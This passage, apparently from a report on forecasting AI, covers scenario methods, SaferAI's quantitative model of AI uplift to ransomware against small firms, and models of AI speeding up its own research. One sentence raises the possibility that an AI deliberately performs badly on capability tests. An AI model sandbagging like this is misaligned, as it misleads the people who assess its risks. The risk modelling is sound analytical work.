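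Scenarios about misuse need to vary more than capability, because futures with the same capability can differ in how well defenders keep up with attackers. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement and international cooperation. Two of the futures, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 for capability. Slow Burn scores 4 for security because defenders mostly keep up with attackers. Open Frontier, where downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best and attackers generally outpace defenders, scores 2.

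The office first used its method in 2023, with more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks cut these to 13, and the experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version keeps the approach, adds job displacement as a sixth uncertainty and rewrites all the scenarios. They leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can test a policy in each one and see where it fails.

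Other authors choose scenarios because they are alarming. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) report on a workshop that their think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. They combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition among developers. They kept five of the 30 combinations, and in three of those AI vastly exceeds human abilities by 2030.

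This doesn't mean they give such AI a 60% chance. They favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them, and they argue that even a 5% chance within five years would oblige governments to prepare. They consider human control of this AI highly unlikely, but they included two futures with it because some companies and officials are aiming for it. That is a reasonable way to choose topics for a security workshop, but counting the scenarios would give a badly misleading picture of what is likely.

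### A single detailed story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research until they surpass people at everything. The authors wrote it one period at a time instead of combining variables, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it again. Later they wrote a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

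AI 2027 drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how governments and companies might respond to events. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy". It relied heavily on extending existing trends up to the end of 2026. After that, the story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and by its own estimate events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than described.

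Many readers took the title as a forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be several years apart. For example, a forecaster might give 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 7% to 2031, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2031, and the forecaster gives an 85% chance that human-level AI will not arrive in 2027.

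Although a set of contrasting scenarios is better for testing a plan, a detailed timeline is better for finding gaps in an argument. If the ransomware team wrote out, month by month, how a new model's release leads to locked files at small firms, it would have to decide who removes the safeguards and how quickly gangs adopt the result. It might also notice that a gang with 10,000 victims has to negotiate with all of them, which could limit losses unless AI does the negotiating. People can also check a timeline's claims later, as several have done with *AI 2027*.

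### Why a good story misleads

Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely at the same time. Suppose the team's story has five steps: a company releases a strong model, someone strips its safeguards, gangs adopt it, small firms fail to improve their defences, and losses double. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

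If each step in a scenario has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier steps, a ten-step scenario has an 11% chance of happening in full. Yet each step helps to explain the next, so a reader may find a longer story easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term *conjunction fallacy* for the error of judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters for the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, although a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break together with an invasion.

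An outcome can be likely even when the exact story leading to it is not. The team's story has a 67% chance of going wrong somewhere. If losses would still double in 30% of those cases, for instance because criminals get past the safeguards on a hosted model, the total chance of doubled losses is 33% + 0.3 × 67%, or about 53%. A reader can therefore doubt most of the events in *AI 2027* and still think AI is likely to become extremely powerful within a few years.

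Writing several scenarios instead of one can cause a different error. In experiments that Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment*, experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The foxes, normally the better forecasters, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, probably because they found it easier to imagine how each scenario might come true.

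### Whether scenarios improve forecasts and decisions

People can learn to avoid some of these mistakes. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to different kinds of training and teamwork. Scenario training lasted about 45 minutes and taught people to imagine more possibilities, use decision trees and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to use reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

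The table gives average first-year Brier scores for forecasters who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores are better. The scale runs from 0 to 2, so the scores are twice what they would be on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for ForecastBench.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
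| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all forecasters, those given scenario training were more accurate than those given no training, and those given probability training were more accurate still. The differences are small, though impressive for 45 minutes of training. The experiment doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier result, because the training included a warning about the error he had found. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the experiment may be weak evidence about forecasts for 2028 or 2030.

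Most people who build scenarios want better decisions more than better forecasts. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran the most realistic test of how scenarios affect decisions, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They held workshops at three American transport agencies planning roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. Experts gave their views on possible investments beforehand, spent a morning on one randomly assigned scenario, and then heard about all the others.

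Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how scenarios affect confidence. Business students became less confident in their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology undergraduates became more confident. Phadnis and colleagues found no overall change. At the port, experts revised 69% of their judgements, but their average confidence was 81% both before and after.

At the third agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. Planners hope scenarios will have this effect, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. There was no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical test also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. It would take decades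 to find out whether the flexible choices were better.

Controlled experiments are less realistic. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than standard planning tools, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions. In *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design*, engineers and students weighed a technology's environmental benefits against its cost, with or without scenarios. Scenarios improved questionnaire scores on six of seven good decision-making practices, but the effects were small.

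These studies, none of which concerned AI, are fair evidence that scenarios change how people think about a decision, but weak evidence that the decisions turn out better.

### "Not predictions"

People who build scenarios often reply that the conjunction problem doesn't apply to them, because they aren't predicting anything. The Government Office for Science makes this point about its own set, and neither CFG nor Hobbs and colleagues give their scenarios probabilities. This reply doesn't work for *AI 2027*, which set out to predict.

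Even for the others it is only partly convincing. Anyone who discards implausible combinations has already roughly judged their probability, without stating the cut-off. Readers also tend to treat scenarios as predictions. In the port workshop, the experts' views shifted towards whichever scenario they had been assigned. When experts changed their judgement of an investment that suited their scenario, 63% of the changes were towards a more favourable view, compared with 47% of changes overall. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the same experts' votes determined which investments suited a scenario. But the scenarios were assigned at random, so the one an expert received was no evidence about the future. If an organisation circulates only one vivid scenario, its staff will probably plan for it.

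Whether the reply holds depends on the decision. Offline backups are fairly cheap and would reduce losses in all six of the ransomware team's scenarios. The insurer can require them without knowing which scenario is most likely, so it doesn't matter here that each detailed scenario is improbable. But the insurer would need to estimate the chance of a surge of claims like the one in Decentralised mayhem before setting aside $50 million for it, because doing so would be wasteful if the chance were 1% and prudent if it were 40%.

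## Turning a misuse scenario into a risk estimate

Before the insurer sets aside $50 million for a surge of claims, it needs an estimate of the expected loss. SaferAI, which ran the expert panel on ransomware, published a method for such estimates in December 2025. Murray and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that people can estimate.
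3. Estimate the risk if attackers don't use AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as the scores rise.
6. Combine the factors by simulation.

The final figure comes from one equation:

yearly risk = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The team's example uses invented numbers. Suppose that, without AI, 100 gangs would each attack 20 small firms a year, 5% of the attacks would succeed, and each success would cost $200,000. The expected loss is 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $20 million a year.

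### Choosing the scenarios

SaferAI defines a scenario by its attacker, its target and its type of attack. Combining five levels of attacker skill with standard lists of targets and attack types gave 560 possible scenarios. SaferAI kept nine, favouring those that were common in past records and dropping those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI. In the simplest, an amateur diverts a company's invoice payments, and in the most advanced, a state's best hackers steal weapons designs. Two of the nine involve ransomware, one against small firms and one against large ones.

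Experts can estimate a scenario only if it is quite specific, so each model covers a small part of cybercrime. SaferAI's model of attacks on small firms includes only gangs of about ten people that get in through flaws in internet-facing software and both steal and lock files. By SaferAI's rough count, 10 of the 80 ransomware gangs that attack firms of this size fit that description. The ransomware team's question covers all of these gangs, so the team can't use the model's total as its answer.

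### Breaking an attack into steps

The chance of success usually needs the most detail of the four factors in the equation, because an attack can fail at many points. A fault tree works back from the harm to everything that has to go wrong first. For a small firm to lose its files, a gang has to get in and reach the valuable files, and the firm has to have no working backup. The gang might get in through a software flaw or with a stolen password.

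Where every step has to succeed, the chances multiply:

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Where any one of several routes is enough, and the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ).

The team might fill in its tree like this:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
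|---|---|---|
| Get in through a software flaw | 15% | 20% |
| Get in with a stolen password | 6% | 10% |
| Get in by either route | 20% | 28% |
| Reach the valuable files | 50% | 50% |
| Firm has no working backup | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 5% | 7% |

The calculation should count steps common to both routes only once. If the team worked out the chance of each complete route and then applied the second formula, it would treat one backup as two independent ones and get 7.4% instead of 7%. The formula also assumes that a gang can try both routes. If trying one rules out the other, the chance of getting in is the chance for the route the gang picks.

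Engineers use fault trees to find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the disaster. This scenario has two, one for each way in, and both include the missing backup. Halving the chance that a firm has no working backup therefore halves the chance of success with AI, from 7% to 3.5%. Halving the chance of getting in through a software flaw lowers it only to about 4.8%.

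An event tree works forward from the locked files to the possible losses. If recovery costs $170,000 on average, and 30% of victims also pay a ransom of $100,000, the expected damage is $170,000 + 0.3 × $100,000, or $200,000.

SaferAI took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 groups by purpose. It left out any step whose failure would not stop the attack, because every extra step lowers the product of the probabilities. If the team added two unnecessary steps, each with an 80% chance of success, its 7% estimate would fall to 4.5%.

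Finer detail makes each question easier to answer and shows which step holds attackers back. But a tree includes only the listed routes, whereas an expert who directly estimates how often gangs get in can draw on all past break-ins, including unexplained ones. Modellers can allow for missing routes with a *leak term*, an extra chance of success by some unlisted means. If the team added a 5% chance of getting in by an unlisted route, its estimate would rise from 7% to 7.9%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, which biases their estimates downwards. However, they avoid splitting a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how.

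### Estimating the risk without AI

The estimate without AI is the *baseline* from which the team measures uplift. SaferAI built its baselines from records of past attacks, but often had to fill gaps with guesses. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal groups that use rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, that 80 of the 200 attacked firms of the right size, that 32 of the 80 both stole and locked files, and that about 10 of the 32 got in through flaws in internet-facing software. Their range for the final number was 1 to 40 groups.

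The number of attempts was harder still. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 500 a day for each criminal. It probably counted every malicious email or automated scan. SaferAI made three estimates of its own:

- The hours that a ten-person gang can work suggested about 150 attacks a year.
- Records of successful attacks suggested about 350.
- The income needed to keep a gang together suggested about 400.

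It settled on 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The second and third estimates assumed that about 10% of attacks succeed technically, whether or not the victim pays. But SaferAI's most likely values for the nine uncertain technical steps multiply to only about 6%, which would raise the estimate based on the same records of successful attacks from 350 attempts a year to more than 500. A baseline like this is better than an unsupported guess, but it can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

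SaferAI had a cybersecurity expert review each baseline. To test one reviewer, it falsified three of the twelve probabilities he received and gave a false justification for each. It raised one from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and cut the third from 90% to 25%. He objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works, at least for cyberattacks.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person who knew that some values might be false. The published log covers only the falsified estimates, so it doesn't show whether he also objected to genuine ones. He objected only mildly to the two inflated values, calling both a little high and suggesting 60% in place of the false 85%. Together, the two inflated values would have more than doubled the estimated chance of a successful attack. Estimates that each seem slightly high to a reviewer may therefore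 produce a total that is far too high.

### From test scores to attacks

The next task is to connect the baseline to what AI can do. Murray and colleagues say that some of the most comprehensive evidence comes from experiments comparing people working with and without AI, but such experiments are expensive and soon out of date. The researchers chose benchmarks instead because developers can run them cheaply on every new model.

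SaferAI wanted benchmarks that were relevant to attacks, widely accepted and still too hard for the best AI. It also wanted realistic tasks that it could rank by difficulty and score without another AI model's judgement. Of two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, it used two. It used Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, for steps that involve creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve breaking into real systems. BountyBench's tasks come from real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

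SaferAI's experts estimated each factor for attackers whose AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty more than nine times out of ten. They did this for different levels of difficulty, and the modeller can fill in the values between their estimates.

A puzzle score is only loosely related to some of the factors. Some of SaferAI's experts thought that the criminal services that rent out ransomware kept new gangs out by choosing whom to admit, and that technical skill was not the barrier. One such service had required a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts doubted that gangs would want to make many more attacks, since that might attract attention. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

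It is also unclear which level of difficulty a real AI system has reached, since systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In SaferAI's ranking of 47 BountyBench tasks, the best system it knew of had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than 113. This was tasks 1 to 14, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve all fourteen, although it had solved only two of them. The system had also solved three much harder tasks, so the estimate of its ability could be too high or too low.

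AI systems have since surpassed these scores. SaferAI's "state of the art" refers to the autumn of 2025, long before OpenAI's newest models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. For a forecast made in December 2026, SaferAI's second set of results, for an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks, is probably the better starting point. But the risk model assigns the same risk to all systems that can do this, even if some are much stronger than others. To distinguish between them, the team would need harder tests, such as cyber ranges, and would have to consult its experts again.

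### Combining the factors

Suppose the team's experts estimate that in June 2028, with AI, 120 gangs will each make 30 attempts a year, 7% of the attempts will succeed, and each success will cost $220,000. The expected loss is 120 × 30 × 0.07 × $220,000, or about $55.4 million a year. That is 2.8 times the expected loss without AI.

The increases of 20%, 50%, 40% and 10% add up to 120%, but the total rises by 177% because the factors multiply. SaferAI uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to divide the increase fairly among the factors. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its multiplier (1.2 for a 20% increase) divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier (2.77).

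| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Growth | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times | 18% |
| Attempts per gang | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times | 40% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 1.4 times | 33% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 times | 9% |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $55.4 million | 2.8 times | 100% |

The number of attempts contributes most, so the team should look first at whatever limits how many firms a gang can attack.

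Like SaferAI's models, the calculation assumes that every gang has full use of the AI. If safeguards kept half the gangs from using it, the expected loss would be about $38 million, roughly halfway between the two totals. SaferAI's models also leave out new defences that firms might adopt in response.

The factor that contributes least to the increase can still contribute a great deal of uncertainty. Suppose the experts think that the average damage per success could be anywhere from $60,000 to $660,000, and is most likely $150,000. For quantities like this one, SaferAI uses the *PERT distribution*, a smooth curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

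(a + 4m + b) / 6.

In thousands of dollars, that is (60 + 600 + 660)/6 = 220, the figure in the table. If the team had used the most likely value instead, it would have forecast a loss of $37.8 million, about a third too low. With the other factors fixed, the eleven-fold range in damage makes the total vary by the same factor, from $15 million to $166 million.

All four factors are uncertain, but they are unlikely to all be at their highest or lowest at once. The usual way to combine their ranges is *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. SaferAI draws every value in a run from one expert's ranges, so the results also preserve disagreements between experts. If one expert's totals centre on $20 million and another's on $200 million, the runs form two clusters. The mean of all the runs is about $110 million, which neither expert thinks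 likely, so the team should look at the spread of results as well as the mean.

### When one cause affects several factors

The width of that spread depends on whether the errors in the factors are correlated. Suppose each of the four factors has a 90% chance of being between half and double its central estimate. If the errors are independent, the product has about a 90% chance of being between a quarter of its central estimate and four times it. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the 90% range widens to between one-sixteenth and sixteen times the central estimate. For a central estimate of $55 million, the range is $14 million to $220 million with independent errors and $3.4 million to $880 million with perfectly correlated ones.

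Some of the factors are probably correlated. When attacks succeed more often, more criminals have a reason to attempt them. Murray and colleagues mention this link but leave it out of their model.

Success at different steps of an attack can also depend on a common cause, such as the gang's skill. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, so treating four steps as independent would give about a 6% chance of completing all of them. The correct chance is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is 21%, more than three times as high.

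A *Bayesian network* can represent this. It is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. In the example, arrows would run from the gang's skill to each of the four steps. Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities when they get new evidence. If they learn that a gang has succeeded at two steps, the chance that it is skilled rises from 50% to 94%.

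SaferAI's networks have arrows from the benchmark scores to the factors, but no node for skill. SaferAI instead asks experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. This can work, because a gang that has got through the early steps is probably skilled. In the example, experts who took this into account would answer 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, which multiply to the correct 21%. An expert who pictured an average gang at every step would answer 50% four times and get 6%. Experts can easily make this mistake when they fill in dozens of estimates.

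If testers fail to draw out everything an AI can do, or if the AI deliberately performs badly, every factor that depends on the test scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues did not include the chance of such underestimation, but they expect that it would outweigh every other factor if they did.

### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues estimated that AI at the level of autumn 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur invoice fraud, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. The estimates were higher still for an AI that solved every benchmark task. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse.

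The seven-out-of-nine result doesn't show how much of cybercrime AI makes worse, because SaferAI chose only scenarios in which it expected AI to help. The human panel covered only ransomware against small firms, where its totals were much higher than those of the simulated experts. The other eight estimates rely on the simulated experts.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm fell. The simulated experts predicted that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because they often replaced lopsided baseline ranges, which included a small chance of very high values, with narrower, more even ones. Under the PERT formula, a range of 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 13.5. Narrowing the range to 5 to 15 lowers the mean to 10, even though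 the most likely value stays the same. This narrowing may also have hidden some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and suggests using the results to compare risks and set priorities. This is sensible, although even a ranking of the nine scenarios would depend heavily on the simulated experts. The better reason to build such a model is that people can find out where it is wrong. For example, SaferAI's small-firm model predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, which should be large enough for companies that track ransomware to notice. If the rise doesn't appear, SaferAI will know which estimate to revise.

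### Precise numbers and broad bands

The team reports $55.4 million to three significant figures, although each estimate behind it could be wrong by a factor of two. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones. SaferAI may have added to the problem by telling its simulated experts to avoid round numbers and be as accurate as they could. An answer of 37% looks more careful than 40% but rests on no more evidence. The team should report something like "$55 million, plausibly $14 million to $220 million".

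An expected loss can also mislead when successful attacks are rare. Suppose attackers try to cause a large blackout ten times a year, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and a success costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year, but there is a 95% chance that a given year has no blackout. SaferAI's simulation doesn't show this year-to-year variation, because its ranges describe uncertainty about averages. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

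Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid precise probabilities altogether. They argue that where there are few or no past cases, assessors should choose between broad bands that span orders of magnitude. Their method places each scenario at one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine levels of likelihood. A table then converts the two levels into one of ten levels of risk. For the likelihood, they suggest a short chain:

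P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Wisakanto and colleagues also look for dangers more widely than SaferAI does. Because an AI model doesn't have separate parts with known failure rates, the assessor considers what harm could come from each of the system's capabilities, what it knows and what it can access. This approach is less likely to miss an unfamiliar danger, but Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

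Bands make it obvious that an estimate is rough, but they don't reduce its uncertainty. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten, and an assessor puts the first probability in the chain between 10% and 100% and the other two between 1% and 10%. The product could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%, a thousandfold range.

Bands this wide can also hide the effect the team wants to measure. Its estimates of $20 million without AI and $55.4 million with AI would both fall in a band from $10 million to $100 million, so AI would appear to make no difference. A ministry deciding whether to worry more about blackouts or engineered epidemics could use bands, because the expected harms might differ by a factor of a thousand. The insurer has to set a premium, so it needs the finer estimate and its range.

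## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The loss estimate for June 2028 depends on how capable AI will be by then, which the team projected from a trend with a fixed doubling time. But AI companies now use AI to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. If this speeds up their research, better models will arrive sooner and speed it up further, and a forecast that assumes a fixed doubling time will be too low.

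The trend already includes some speedup from AI, because developers had AI assistants when they built the more recent models. Suppose AI assistance currently makes progress 1.25 times as fast, and capability doubles every four months. Without AI, it would double every five months. If the speedup stays at 1.25, the trend continues and needs no correction. If the speedup grows to 2, the doubling time falls to 2.5 months. A forecaster who instead halves four months to two counts the existing 1.25 speedup twice. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, found a similar mistake in its own forecasting model and corrected it in August 2026.

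A forecaster can leave out any growth in AI's help with research, multiply the pace of research by an estimate of that help, or model the whole feedback loop between AI and AI research. METR leaves the growth out when it extends its trend line. There is some case for this, because other changes could bend the trend downwards. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that growth in computing power may slow as companies run short of chips, investment and energy. This slowdown could roughly cancel the effect of AI's growing help, but there is no particular reason to expect that it will.

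### How far a multiplier can go

If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If half the work becomes ten times faster, the whole goes 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work.

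The share of code that AI writes can differ from the share of research work it does. If researchers used to spend a fifth of their time typing code and AI now writes all of it instantly, research goes 1.25 times as fast.

Faster research speeds up only part of AI progress, since some of it comes from buying more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon and more computing power for the rest. On that estimate, doubling the pace of software research would multiply the growth rate by 0.54 + 0.46 × 2, or 1.46. METR's doubling time would drop from 129 days to 88.

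The ransomware team can apply this to its earlier example, with a 20-hour horizon in December 2026, a four-month doubling time and a break-in that takes a skilled person 40 hours.

| Pace of software research over the 18 months | Horizon in June 2028 | Success at the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 453 hours | 81% |
| Rises steadily to twice as fast | 930 hours | 87% |
| Twice as fast throughout | 1,900 hours | 91% |
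| Five times as fast throughout | 141,000 hours | 99% |

The horizon in the last row is about 70 working years, far beyond what METR can measure. Yet the chance of a successful break-in rises by less than a quarter, because it was already high. Research speed-ups matter much more for attacks that AI can't yet carry out, such as one that would take a skilled team many months.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

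A multiplier is a number that the forecaster chooses. In a model of the loop, AI's own progress determines it.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips is fixed. *Software efficiency* is the amount of useful AI work the company gets from each chip. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

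To double software efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The workforce doing it is twice as large, so the time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the last but has twice the workforce, so it takes 79% as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research, so it takes 35% longer even with twice the workforce. The table starts from a first doubling of six months.

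| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 59 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 20 months |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates even without new chips, which researchers call a *software intelligence explosion*. With r at 1.5, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 29 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress could happen before then.

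In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and average the results of research on three fields of AI. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months of fully automated research. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Their average also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This seems too high, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, and Tadepalli's model allows at most a doubling. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubles the speed of progress, as in the formula above, the same r of about 1.4 gives 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast. The result depends more on r, and above all on whether it is greater than 1.

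### What is known about r

Tadepalli collects the published estimates and adds one of his own. The last column shows how long the second doubling would take if the first took six months.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 6.9 months |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 5.7 months |
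| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 5.3 months |
| Computer vision, another 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 5.2 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 4.3 months |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but is the least like building a modern AI system. The same paper describes the evidence on r as inconclusive.

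The ranges also leave out several possible errors. One study measured the research workforce by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses useful work from neighbouring fields. Most estimates measure how efficiently a company can *train* a model of a given ability, although the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the company can *run* one. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years. Some software improvements help only on large computers, so researchers may have credited software with gains that needed more chips, which would make r too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Chan and colleagues discuss all of these problems and add that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year.

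Tadepalli objects to using a single r. The usual model treats enough mediocre researchers as a substitute for a brilliant one, which implies that some number of first-year students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates *efficiency*, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, from *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, while a company that improves only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

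For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92/0.86, which gives the 1.07 in the table. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in its tests. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1, although the tests contain mostly software tasks and may not resemble research as a whole.

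Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty about efficiency growth by publishing how much computation their models need for a fixed task each year.

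These calculations mostly concern research that AI has largely taken over. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop could sustain itself before that point. Their condition depends on the product of the return to research, the gain in capability from better algorithms, and the extra research effort that each gain in capability brings. They have almost no evidence on the third factor, because studies of how much AI helps don't report it in a usable form.

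By one estimate, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by about 15%. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so AI would have to increase research effort about sevenfold every year. A rough calculation by the same researchers, based on the past two years, suggests that the actual gain is smaller.

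### Models of the whole loop

In 2023, Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model, one of the first detailed models of this process. Like Cotra's biological anchors, it started from an estimate of the computation needed to train human-level AI. It then divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As AI took over more of these tasks, research sped up, software became more efficient, and each chip did more useful work. A central assumption was how much more computation AI would need to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them.

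With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model uses a similar method but adds the wider economy, so that AI's economic effects feed back into its development. Its middle settings give 2034. Neither model was designed mainly to forecast what happens after AI has automated all AI research.

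The AI Futures Model replaces the comparison with the brain with METR's time horizons. It has three stages:

- AI learns to do all of a company's coding.
- AI learns *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
- AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

Coding matters less in the later stages, because a company that can write any program instantly still has to wait for chips to run its experiments. Further acceleration then depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Under the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only cause of acceleration. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings get faster.

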